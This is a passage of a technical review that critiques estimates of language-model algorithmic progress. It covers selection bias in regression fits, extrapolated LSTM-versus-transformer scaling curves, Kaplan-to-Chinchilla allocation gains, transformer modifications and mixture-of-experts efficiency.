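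The 17.9% in the second row is what the general trend predicts for any model published two years later. The preferred fit, which produced these shares, contains no transformer term, so an LSTM with the same parameters, text and date would have received the same figure. The row therefore contains no information about how much the transformer architecture contributed to the improvement over the LSTM.

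The Shapley shares cannot be compared with the 23% log share, because they divide up a reduction in predicted perplexity, while the log share divides up multiples of compute. The Shapley shares also rest on point estimates, and Ho and colleagues offer them only as illustrations.

### Selection bias

In the formula, the quality of methods depends only on the date, as if all developers had equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can badly distort the result. Developers differ in the quality of their methods, and they choose how much compute and text to use after seeing how well those methods work in smaller experiments. If quality and scale are correlated among developers in the same year, the estimated effect of one will include some of the effect of the other.

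Whitfill simplifies the formula to text alone, with unlimited parameters and no irreducible loss. He gives each model a term ε for how far its methods are ahead of or behind the trend for its year. The true relationship is then

ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β_year·(Y − Y₀) − β·ε

and the true rate of progress is g = β_year/β. Nobody has data on ε, so the fit leaves it out. Let κ be the covariance between ln D and ε, V the variance of ln D around its own trend over time, and r the yearly growth in ln D. With enough data, the fitted exponent approaches

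β̂ = β·(1 + κ/V)

and the error in the rate of progress approaches

ĝ − g = −(g + r)·κ/(V + κ)

As long as V + κ is positive, the error has the opposite sign to κ. If developers with better methods also use more text, κ is positive, so the fit overstates the effect of text and understates progress. If better methods let developers succeed with less text, κ is negative and the fit overstates progress. Whitfill finds both explanations plausible and does not claim to know which effect dominates.

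The error can be large. Whitfill simulated data using the dates and training set sizes from Ho and colleagues, with true progress set at 45% a year. The average estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between developer quality and training set size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He had to assume how much developers differ in quality, which affects these results, and he warns against taking the exact sizes seriously.

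He also gives a tentative reason to think the actual estimate is too high. β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments with fixed methods, where selection can't occur, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Because the rate of progress has β in its denominator, the estimated rate could be about nine times too high. At a ninth of that rate, the nine-year total would shrink from 22,000× to about 3×, less than the estimated gain from the transformer alone.

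Selection is unlikely to explain all of that gap. Whitfill's two results together imply that

g + r = (ĝ + r)·β̂/β

With the preprint's constants, ĝ is about 0.9 per year. If selection alone had lowered the exponent from 0.37 to 0.04, the true g would be negative whenever training sets grew by more than about 12% a year, and they grew far faster than that. Methods would then have been getting worse throughout the deep learning boom, so something else must account for much of the difference. One possible explanation is that the experimental exponent describes only the loss above the irreducible level, while the statistical one describes the whole loss. Ho and colleagues put little weight on this and point instead to the range of compute in their data, over which curves with quite different exponents look alike. Whitfill calls his argument for the factor of nine a first-pass argument.

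The note does not discuss the transformer, but the same algebra extends to it. Add a transformer term to the equation, and let G be the transformer's true gain, measured here as a saving in text. The estimate then approaches

ln Ĝ = (ln G + δ_T)/(1 + δ_D)

where δ_T is how much better the other methods of transformer developers were, compared with those of other developers in the same year with the same amount of text. δ_D measures how quality varies with the amount of text, with date and architecture held fixed. Knowing which models are transformers therefore doesn't protect the estimate. If early adopters also had better tokenization, tuning or data, δ_T is positive and the transformer gets the credit. A negative δ_D inflates the gain by making the curve too flat. With δ_D at −0.5 and δ_T at zero, a true gain of 3.1× would appear as 9.6×. A positive δ_D would hide part of the gain instead.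 The first problem seems likely to have raised the estimate, given how many other practices changed around 2018, but the sign of the second is unknown.

Ho has since accepted much of the criticism. Writing for Epoch AI, he calls the assumption of equal quality across labs clearly false and Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal." He adds that earlier estimates, including his own, mostly failed to account for better data and for innovations whose benefit grows with compute. He still thinks progress has been fast, because estimates made in different ways all show gains of several times a year. However, he concedes that these estimates mostly share similar weaknesses. His best guess is now about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though this also includes improvements made after pre-training.

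More published results would not remove the bias, because developers would still choose both the methods and the scale. Whitfill suggests looking for something that changed developers' compute budgets without affecting their methods, or running experiments in which the researcher sets both.

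## The LSTM and the transformer compared across training budgets

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes on the same text, fitted a loss curve to each architecture, and extended the curves to 2023 training budgets. The transformer's curve was steeper, so its compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM grows with the budget. They attribute most of the efficiency gains they could trace to the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

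The first version of the paper, from November 2025, put the total gain by 2023 at 6,930×, and the revised version puts it at 3,360×. The whole reduction comes from the step from the LSTM to the transformer, which fell from 725× to 352×. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still has the older total. The revised paper's abstract also weakens the claim about scaling exponents to "evidence for" a difference.

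### The models and their training

The study compares an LSTM with three transformers. The LSTM is a plain single-layer network, and most of its settings come from a 2017 study by Gábor Melis and colleagues. The Modern Transformer is a small version of a current design. The Retro Transformer is the same network with four later changes undone: the activation function in its feed-forward networks, the way its layers rescale their inputs, the way it marks each token's position, and its learning-rate schedule. The Kaplan Transformer's performance was calculated from the Retro Transformer's rather than measured, to show what would have happened if developers had followed Kaplan's rule for compute allocation.

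Gundlach and colleagues trained each network at eight widths, from 32 to 256, where width is the length of the vector that represents a token. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 11.2 million. The transformers had one layer for every 16 units of width, so they ranged from 2 layers to 16, while the LSTMs always had one layer.

The models trained on passages of 128 tokens from C4, a public collection of web pages. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual Chinchilla recommendation. The extra text was a precaution against stopping a run before the point at which a model of its size is the best use of the compute. A run that continues past that point still includes it. The largest transformer used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP and the largest LSTM about 3 × 10^16, by the 6ND formula. All the training ran on eight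 graphics processors.

The researchers put as much effort into tuning the LSTM as the transformers. For each network, they tried learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 on at least four model sizes, then searched more finely around the best values. They fitted a trend between the best learning rate and the network's width and used it to set the rate at every size.

The researchers also trained the LSTM with a modern recipe, using AdamW, a current optimizer, and the same type of learning-rate schedule as the Modern Transformer. They left out dropout. LSTM developers had relied on it when they trained repeatedly on small texts, but here removing it lowered the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. The transformer's gain over the LSTM is therefore much closer to a measure of architecture alone than the gains in the translation comparisons were. But this LSTM is better than one a developer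 could have trained in 2012, so the study leaves out whatever LSTMs gained from better recipes.

### The fitted curves

For each network, Gundlach and colleagues took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, kept the points above 10^16 FLOP, and fitted the curve L = 1.9 + A·C^(−α).

| Network | A | α | Fitted loss at 10^16 FLOP | Fitted loss at 10^17 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
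| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

The irreducible loss of 1.9 is the same for all three because it should depend on the text, not the network. When the researchers let it vary between 1.3 and 2.2, each network's best fit was close to 1.9. Other groups have found values from about 1.7 to 2.0 for similar web text.

The two transformers have nearly parallel curves. The four changes since 2017 made the transformer slightly better but changed little about how it scales. The LSTM's curve is clearly flatter. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 19 percent of the transformer's loss above 1.9 but only 14 percent of the LSTM's.

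At a loss of 5.3, which the Modern Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needs 6.3 times as much compute. At a loss of 4.4, it needs 26 times as much. These two figures are the study's most direct evidence that the gain grows with scale, but the second seems to rely on extrapolating the LSTM's fitted curve. On that curve, the LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach 4.4, more than twenty times the compute of its largest run.

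### The gain as a function of compute

Suppose a Modern Transformer trained with compute C_T reaches the same loss as an LSTM trained with compute C_L. The irreducible loss is the same on both sides and cancels out:

86.2·C_T^(−0.093) = 39.7·C_L^(−0.067)

Solving for C_L and dividing by C_T gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C_L / C_T = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.067) · C_T^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 9.4 × 10^(−6) · C_T^0.388

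The exponent on C_T is 0.388, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.388, or about 2.4. For the Retro Transformer, the exponent is 0.328 and the multiplier is about 2.1.

The gain can therefore keep rising for years without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at about 77× for the budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared. At 2023 budgets, the same Retro Transformer has a gain of about 1,300× over the same LSTM, and only the amount of compute has changed. They estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.2-fold a year, which is enough to increase the gain by about 60 percent a year.

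Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version of the study to estimate the gain at a fixed training budget. Extended to 2025, the first version gives a total gain of 21,400×. Holding every model to 10^18 FLOP reduces the total to 155× and lengthens the efficiency doubling time from about 7 months to about 13. The revised curves give nearly the same fixed-budget gain, about 160×. Forethought points out that almost all of the fixed-budget gain still comes from the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, so everything invented afterwards contributes very little.

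### Whose budget stays fixed

"The gain at 10^22 FLOP" is ambiguous when the curves have different slopes. It could mean how much more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP, or how much less a transformer needs to match an LSTM trained with 10^22 FLOP. The two gains would be equal if the curves were parallel. Here the first is larger, because a transformer reaches a lower loss than an LSTM with the same budget, and the LSTM falls further behind at lower losses.

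If the LSTM's compute is the fixed quantity, the same equation gives

C_L / C_T = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093) · C_L^(1 − 0.067/0.093)

and the gain grows by about 1.9× per tenfold increase instead of 2.4×. The rounded fits give these values:

| Fixed budget (FLOP) | Modern, transformer's budget fixed | Modern, LSTM's budget fixed | Retro, transformer's budget fixed | Retro, LSTM's budget fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
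| 10^16 | 15× | 7× | 14× | 7× |
| 10^18 | 91× | 26× | 62× | 22× |
| 10^20 | 540× | 93× | 280× | 70× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3,600× | 360× | 1,400× | 230× |

The last row uses the budget that Gundlach and colleagues assign to 2023. A Retro Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would reach a loss of 2.7. An LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, which gives the 1,400× figure. An LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would reach a loss of 3.2. A Retro Transformer could match that with 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP, about 230× less compute.

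Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The larger is how much more compute the models of 2023 would have needed without the transformer. The smaller is how much less compute the transformer needs to match the best LSTM that a developer could have trained in 2023. The paper defines the gain as f(C), where C is the older method's compute, which points to the smaller figure. But the published total of 3,360× agrees with the fits only if the transformer's budget is fixed. With the LSTM's budget fixed, the total would be about 600×.

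The 2023 budget was chosen from Epoch AI's trendline for notable models, not from the year's largest training run. At 10^25 FLOP, the Retro Transformer's gain over the LSTM would be about 12,000×. Ho and colleagues assumed that the transformer's gain was the same at every scale, and estimated it at 7.2× in their preprint and 9.6× in the NeurIPS version.

### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text was wrong, and the cost of the error depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that cost without training any models. They treat the loss law from the Chinchilla work as the truth:

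L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Under Kaplan's rule, a model with compute budget C has about 3.6 × 10^(−6)·C^0.73 parameters and trains on about 4.6 × 10^4·C^0.27 tokens. Putting these values into the law gives the model's loss. The researchers then calculate the least compute needed to reach the same loss with the best split between parameters and tokens. The gain is C divided by that amount.

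At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, for which the scaling law predicts a loss of 2.22. The best split of the same compute is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, with a predicted loss of 2.12. The difference of 0.1 nats is equivalent to a 3.7× difference in training compute.

The gain is 2.6× at 10^16 FLOP, where Kaplan's rule makes models too small. It falls to almost exactly 1× at 10^19, where the two rules agree, and is still only 1.2× at 10^20. Above that, Kaplan's models are increasingly too large, and the gain reaches about 18× at 10^24. This pattern fits one of the explanations in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* for why nobody corrected the rule until 2022, that the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large. The post's other explanation is that finding the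 mistake took a series of expensive runs.

The calculation assumes that developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan's rule exactly. It also depends on the steepness of the Chinchilla curve, on which loss above the floor falls with compute to the power 0.154, compared with the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured in their own transformers. Following Kaplan's rule at the 2023 budget leaves the loss above the floor 22 percent higher than it needs to be. On a curve with an exponent of 0.093, a 22 percent excess corresponds to a compute gain of about 8.6×, more than double the 3.7× from the Chinchilla curve. The study uses the flatter curve for architecture and the steeper one for compute allocation, which makes allocation look less important relative to architecture.

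### How the pieces make 3,360×

The total is a product:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

| Step | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Kaplan Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture of experts | about 2.6× | 12% |

Gundlach and colleagues derive the 352× from the gap between the LSTM and the Retro Transformer. Both models had enough text for their size in the experiments, so the gap already reflects good compute allocation. They extend it to 2023, where it is about 1,300×, and divide by 3.7 to get the gain of a transformer trained by Kaplan's rule. The next step multiplies by 3.7 and restores the 1,300×, so the Chinchilla correction changes only how the total divides between the two steps. With the 8.6× above in place of 3.7×, the step to the Kaplan Transformer would shrink to about 150×, or 62 percent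 of the log total, and allocation would rise to about a quarter.

The 72 percent figure also compares a well-allocated LSTM with a badly allocated transformer. That may reflect the history, since developers adopted transformers first and corrected the allocation later. But a comparison with equal allocation is a better measure of architecture alone, and in that comparison the gain from switching is 1,300×, or 88 percent.

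The last factor, 2.6×, combines about 1.3× from the four changes that separate the Modern from the Retro Transformer with about 2× for mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues took the 2× from other work and assume it is the same at every scale. Forethought thinks it is too low and cites two studies that found that the gain grows with scale, one reporting 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20 FLOP. A commenter on *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, the researchers' announcement of the paper, reads another study as showing 3× to 6×, provided the mixture-of-experts models get several times as much text per active parameter. With 7× instead of 2×, the total would be about 11,800× and the 72 percent would fall to 63 percent.

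The 1.3× figure has a similar problem. The exponents of the two transformers differ by 0.004, which the study treats as no difference. On the fitted curves, this raises the Modern Transformer's gain over the Retro Transformer from 1.1× at 10^16 FLOP to about 2× at the 2023 budget. The difference in exponents may well be noise, but the fits cannot show that without also showing how much noise there is in the 0.022 difference between the Retro Transformer and the LSTM.

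Gundlach and colleagues compare their total with the 22,000× from Ho and colleagues. In the first version of their study, the total was smaller by a factor of about 3, and they suggested that better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations made up the difference. The revised total is smaller by a factor of 6.5. "The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)" had found the original match suspiciously close, because the study leaves out methods for handling long texts, which should have contributed something. The larger gap allows for a larger contribution from those methods. The rough agreement is still not strong support for either number, since both are extrapolations to budgets at which nobody trained the older models.

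### How far the curves stretch

Epoch AI's newsletter, discussing the first version, describes the extrapolation as heroic. The experiments stop at about 10^18 FLOP for transformers and below 10^17 for LSTMs, but the conclusions reach to 10^23, about five orders of magnitude beyond the transformer experiments. The estimate that an LSTM would need 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to match a 2023 transformer extends the LSTM's curve by more than eight orders of magnitude. The fits use only points above 10^16 FLOP, so the LSTM's exponent comes from less than one order of magnitude of compute.

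Small errors grow large over such distances. Finding the LSTM's compute means raising a ratio of losses to the power 1/0.067, or about 15, so a 1 percent error in the ratio changes the gain by 16 percent. Even rounding the LSTM's exponent to three decimals can change the 2023 gain by a factor of about 1.5.

The revised paper tests how much the total changes when the gap between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger. If the curves must keep their measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. If the exponent changes but the coefficient A does not, the total ranges from 17× to 2.16 million×.

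The wider range overstates the uncertainty because it comes from changing the exponent alone, which shifts the whole curve, including the part that the experiments measured. At the low end of that range, the LSTM would have a loss of about 4.5 at 10^16 FLOP and would beat the transformer there, but the fit to the actual runs gives the LSTM a loss of 5.3. The relevant range is 485× to 35,860×, which still spans a factor of 74.

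This range comes from a chosen variation of 25 percent rather than a measured error, so it isn't a confidence interval. Other evidence suggests that the true gap could lie outside it. In Droppo and Elibol's speech experiments, the transformer's exponent was 1.18 times the LSTM's, compared with 1.33 times for the Retro Transformer here. If the ratio for text matched the one for speech, and the LSTM's curve still passed through its measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the Retro Transformer's gain at the 2023 budget would be about 130×, not 1,400×. The transformer would remain the largest single source of progress in the study, but the total gain would be only a few hundred×.

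Epoch AI also objects that the scale-dependence could itself depend on scale. The curves may be straight on a logarithmic plot between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP and bend later. This is a particular concern with such small models because each has a table with a vector for every one of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. At a width of 32, that table holds 1.6 million numbers, which is essentially the entire model. A single LSTM layer of width 256 adds only about half a million parameters, so the table accounts for almost all of an LSTM's parameters and most of its arithmetic. In the largest transformer, by contrast, the layers hold more than half of the parameters. An LSTM layer would only outgrow the table at a width of more than 6,000. The extrapolation therefore takes an exponent fitted to LSTMs that consist mostly of the vocabulary table and applies it to LSTMs that would consist mostly of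 recurrent layers.

Results from small models have misled researchers before. Gundlach and colleagues think Kaplan's rule was mistaken partly because his models were small and he left out the parameters in the token table. Gundlach and colleagues count those parameters, but their largest model is much smaller than Kaplan's.

They defend the scale of their experiments as only slightly below that of papers that first explored many of these methods, such as the one by Melis and colleagues. They also compare their transformer's exponent, 0.093, with published ones. It falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Tomer Porian and colleagues found using the same tokenizer and slightly different web text. This is good evidence that the transformer runs were sound, but it doesn't support the LSTM's exponent, which affects the gap just as much.

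### Possible handicaps for each network

The 128-token passages probably reduce the transformer's advantage, which in Kaplan's experiments came mostly after the first hundred tokens. Fewer than a quarter of the positions in these passages come after that point. The models of 2023 used far longer contexts, so the transformer's real gain over the LSTM could be larger for them than the curves show.

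The LSTM had its own handicap, in how it was trained. Training a recurrent network means tracing each error back through the earlier steps that led to it, usually for only a fixed number of steps to save computation. Here the limit was 32 tokens. The LSTM could carry information further than that, but its training did not directly reward it for doing so, and three quarters of the positions in a 128-token passage come after the first 32. The cut-off might also make the LSTM's curve flatter than it should be. If larger LSTMs make better use of distant text, as Kaplan and colleagues found for larger transformers, the cut-off holds them back more than smaller ones.

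Keeping the LSTM at one layer is the choice most open to question, since the transformers grew deeper as they grew wider. Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons for it. One layer did best among the 10-million-parameter LSTMs that Melis and colleagues tuned, and the best number of layers rose only slowly with size. Droppo and Elibol's rule for the proportions of an LSTM also gives one layer in this range. In Gundlach and colleagues' own check, one layer was noticeably better than two at both the smallest and the largest size. These reasons are convincing for models of up to 11 million parameters, but less so for an LSTM with a thousand times as many, the scale to which the results are extrapolated.

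The study also leaves out LSTM designs published after 2018, such as the Mogrifier LSTM (2019) and xLSTM (2024). This makes sense for a history of progress, because developers in 2017 didn't have them. But the study therefore measures the transformer's gain over the LSTM as it stood when most researchers stopped working on it, not over the best possible recurrent network.

The researchers concede that better settings could shrink the gap or even change how the networks scale. They found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas a large field has spent years working out the settings for scaling transformers. They say a full search at every size would become too expensive for much larger models.

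Even a search at a moderately larger size would be informative. The published fit predicts a loss of about 4.0 for a one-layer LSTM trained with 10^19 FLOP. The prediction falls to about 3.9 if the exponent gap is a quarter smaller and rises to about 4.1 if it is a quarter larger. Differences of a tenth of a nat are easy to measure, and 10^19 FLOP is less than a thousandth of the 2023 budget. Finding a deeper or better-trained LSTM with a loss well below 3.9 would show that much of the 352× came from how the study built and trained its LSTM.

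## What changes to the transformer since 2017 have added

Changes to the transformer after 2017 contribute only about 2.6× to Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360×. That is 1.3× from four smaller changes multiplied by 2× from mixture of experts. Both figures are open to dispute, the one for mixture of experts much more so.

### What the changes do

Attention by itself compares tokens without regard to their order, so the 2017 transformer marked each position by adding a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to the token's vector. Rotary encoding instead rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R(m) is the rotation for position m, comparing a query q at position m with a key k at position n gives

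R(m)q · R(n)k = q · R(n − m)k

The result depends on how far apart the tokens are, not on where they stand in the text.

Normalization rescales a vector to keep its numbers in a workable range. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, which takes less computation. The position of this step also changed. The 2017 transformer added the output of attention or the feed-forward network to the token's vector and then normalized the sum. Pre-normalization rescales only the copy of the vector that goes into attention or the feed-forward network, which makes training more stable.

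SwiGLU changes the feed-forward network. The original version multiplies the vector x by a matrix, applies a simple function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. SwiGLU adds a third matrix that acts as a gate:

W₂(swish(W₁x) ⊙ W₃x)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). One set of features can then strengthen or suppress another.

Mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to one or a few of them. If a layer has 64 full-sized experts and each token uses one, the layer has 64 times the feed-forward parameters but needs almost the same arithmetic per token.

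All of these changes are architectural.

### One component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. They tried at least three learning rates for each version. Sanderson and colleagues instead started from a small GPT-2 with none of the changes they were testing, then added them.

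| Change | Type | Gundlach and colleagues, 3.6M parameters | Sanderson and colleagues, about 50M | Sanderson and colleagues, about 110M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary positions | architecture | 1.44× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Normalization before instead of after | architecture | 1.87× | – | – |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | architecture | 1.09× | – | – |
| Adding layer normalization | architecture | – | 1.84× | 1.42× |
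| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | architecture | 1.17× | – | – |
| Learning-rate schedule | recipe | under 1.05× | – | – |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | recipe | 1.67× | – | – |

No single change reaches 2×. The optimizer figure doesn't count as progress since 2017, because the first transformer already used Adam, and Gundlach and colleagues found a negligible difference between Adam and AdamW. The schedule is therefore the only recipe change since 2017 in the table, and it added almost nothing. The experiments did not include newer optimizers such as Muon.

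Sanderson and colleagues also estimated two of these gains from older papers, and got about 1.7× for each. For rotary positions, they compared a 65-million-parameter model that used them with a 110-million-parameter model that didn't. The two performed about equally well after the same number of training steps. For layer normalization, they used an LSTM that converged in 60 percent of the usual steps when layer normalization was added. The gain from layer normalization came before the transformer, which included it from the start.

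Sanderson and colleagues' own runs suggest that the gains shrink as models grow. Adding layer normalization, rotary positions and FlashAttention together gave a gain of 3.48× in the smaller model but only 1.80× in the larger one. They nevertheless class these changes as independent of compute, because the changes helped at both sizes. The runs stopped after 50,000 steps, but a full-size version of the model needs about 600,000 to converge, so some of the measured gain may reflect faster learning early in training.

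Two other changes, sparse attention and multi-query attention, had gains below 1× in the smaller model and close to 1× in the larger one (0.964× and 0.931×). Sanderson and colleagues take this as a sign that such changes help only at scale. But the figures for the larger model conflict with their definition of the gain. Both variants ended with a lower loss than the baseline, so each must have reached the baseline's final loss in no more steps than the baseline took, and its gain should be at least 1×.

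### Why the separate gains do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.33× gain from the four changes that separate the Modern Transformer from the Retro Transformer, compared with the 3.55× expected if their separate gains multiplied. When the step from the LSTM is included, multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, but the measured gain at a loss of 5.3 is 7.9× (6.3× in an earlier version of the paper).

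The second comparison adds little to the first, because the 21.7× figure is the 3.55× figure multiplied by a measured gain of about 6× from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. Nearly all of the shortfall therefore comes from the same four changes.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by analogy with a modern car that has the engine of a Model T. It might run worse than the original Model T, because the engine doesn't suit the rest of the car. Suppose, for example, that two changes are each worth 1.1× when added alone to an old model but 2× together, because they suit each other. Removing either one from the new model then costs a factor of 2/1.1, or about 1.8. Multiplying the two losses gives 3.3×, although the changes are worth only 2× together, because both losses include the benefit of combining them.

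The size of the shortfall is less certain, because the separate and combined gains were measured differently. The separate gains come from individual training runs, but the combined gain of 1.33× is the distance between two curves fitted to models of many sizes. Gundlach and colleagues report in a footnote that individual runs would put the combined gain of the four changes at 2.7×, and the gain over the LSTM at 5.9×. If both are measured from individual runs, the four changes fall short of the predicted 3.55× by about a quarter instead of almost two thirds.

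Sanderson and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the smaller shortfall. The gains they measured for each change separately multiply to 3.65× in the smaller model and 1.92× in the larger one, while the changes together gave 3.48× and 1.80×. These differences of 5 or 6 percent are probably noise, because FlashAttention, which saves no operations and should have a gain of exactly 1×, measured 1.06× in the smaller model. They did not include pre-normalization, which had the largest separate gain in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments and could be the component that performs worst when combined with unsuitable ones.

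### Modifications that fail to transfer

Developers kept the changes above, but researchers have proposed many more, usually with a reported gain. Most of these did not hold up when Narang, Chung and colleagues tested them in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They trained dozens of variants of a transformer with 223 million parameters on the same web text with the same settings, and compared their loss and their scores on downstream tasks.

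SwiGLU lowered the baseline's final loss of 1.838 to 1.789, and RMSNorm lowered it to 1.821. Five shorter runs of the baseline differed by only about 0.005, so both improvements look real. The baseline already had pre-normalization, which the team describes as universal by then. Most of the modifications that helped were small, added parameters or computation, or were originally developed in the codebase the team was using.

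Poor implementation probably doesn't explain the failures. The team contacted the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. Poor tuning is harder to rule out, because every variant used the baseline's settings. As a check, the team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two beat the first attempt, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, well above the baseline's 2.182 at the same point in training.

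Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 20 newer modifications. Their baseline had 1.2 billion parameters and already used rotary positions and SwiGLU. They trained every model on 23 billion tokens, with almost exactly the same compute per step, and scored it on 12 benchmarks. They trained the baseline three times to measure how much its score varied by chance. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only two modifications were significantly better than the baseline. One of them, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

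The other success, Softpick, sets weak attention weights to exactly zero. It raised average accuracy only slightly, from 48.3 to 49.2 percent, and the gain may not be statistically significant. Its significance after correction for multiple comparisons relies on a spread estimated from three baseline runs. A test that accounts for having so few runs gives p = 0.0053, above the 0.0026 threshold for 19 comparisons.

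Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each modification either, so some of the 20 might do better with learning rates tuned for them. Still, the two studies are a reason not to estimate progress by multiplying together the gains reported for published improvements.

### How much mixture of experts saves

Mixture of experts is the only change since 2017 whose gain could be comparable to the transformer's own, and estimates of that gain range from under 2× to more than 40×.

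Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts, because routing is hard to get working in very small models. Their estimate of a 2× gain comes from a few earlier studies, including one on image models that found slightly less than 2× and another that found larger gains but did not hold compute equal. They treat 2× as an upper limit for the period to 2023 and note that newer ways of scaling the number of experts may bring gains that grow with compute.

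Early mixture-of-experts designs also brought modest gains in Narang and colleagues' tests. A model with 648 million parameters lowered the loss by 0.053, hardly more than the 0.049 from SwiGLU, which added no parameters. The Switch Transformer, a simplified version that sends each token to one expert, lowered it by 0.080 with 1.1 billion parameters. Yet Sanderson and colleagues take their lower estimate of 7× from the Switch Transformer's inventors, who reported that it trained about seven times faster than a dense model with the same arithmetic per token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Their upper estimate of 11× is the ratio of the processor hours used for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, so it also includes the effects of every other difference between the two models and between their chips.

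Researchers have also disagreed about whether the gain from mixture of experts shrinks or grows with scale. Aidan Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that dense models would overtake mixture of experts beyond a certain size. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, argue that this result came from training every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which leaves the larger ones undertrained. They varied both the amount of training text and the size of the experts. They define granularity, G, as the width of a normal feed-forward network divided by the width of an expert. At G = 2, each expert is half as wide and each token goes to two of them, so the arithmetic per token stays the same but the router has more combinations to choose from.

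From more than 100 runs, they fitted

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the total number of parameters outside the token table. The dense models follow the same formula without the granularity term. According to the fits, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense one trained with 20 times as much compute, and the gain passes 40× at 10^25 FLOP.

This growth is slow. Doubling over five orders of magnitude means an increase of about 15 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, while the transformer's gain over the LSTM more than doubles with each tenfold increase. The growth is slow because the loss curves for mixture of experts and dense models are almost parallel. With compute split optimally between parameters and text, the loss above the floor falls with a fitted exponent of αβ/(α + β), which is 0.065 for mixture of experts and 0.063 for dense models.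 Much of the remaining growth comes from using finer experts at larger scales. The disagreement with the constant 2× is therefore mostly about the size of the gain rather than its growth rate.

The 20× figure is an extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 3.7 billion parameters. The fitted formula predicts that the best mixture-of-experts model for 10^20 FLOP has roughly 30 billion parameters, and that a dense model needs 2 × 10^21 FLOP to match it.

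Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group (2025) provide better evidence in *Towards Greater Leverage*, for which they trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They measured the compute-equivalent gain, which they call "efficiency leverage". They first found the best batch size and learning rate for each type of model, because at large budgets mixture of experts needs bigger batches and a slightly lower learning rate than dense models. The gain rose as each token used a smaller fraction of the experts and as the compute budget grew. For a design that uses 3.1 percent of its experts per token, the fitted law predicts a gain of over 7× at 10^22 FLOP.

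The team then tested the prediction at close to that scale. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model finished with slightly lower loss and slightly better benchmark scores. By the 6ND formula, it used about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, against 3.7 × 10^22 for the dense model, so the gain was at least 7×. One pair of models at one budget isn't enough to confirm that the gain grows, but the result is strong evidence that a modern design saves far more than 2×. It also makes Krajewski and colleagues' curve look too optimistic, since steady growth from 20× would put the gain near 26× at 10^22 FLOP.

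The gains vary partly because a mixture-of-experts design involves many choices. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier scaling laws, none of which covers total parameters, active parameters, amount of text and expert size together. Each gain therefore applies to a particular family of designs.

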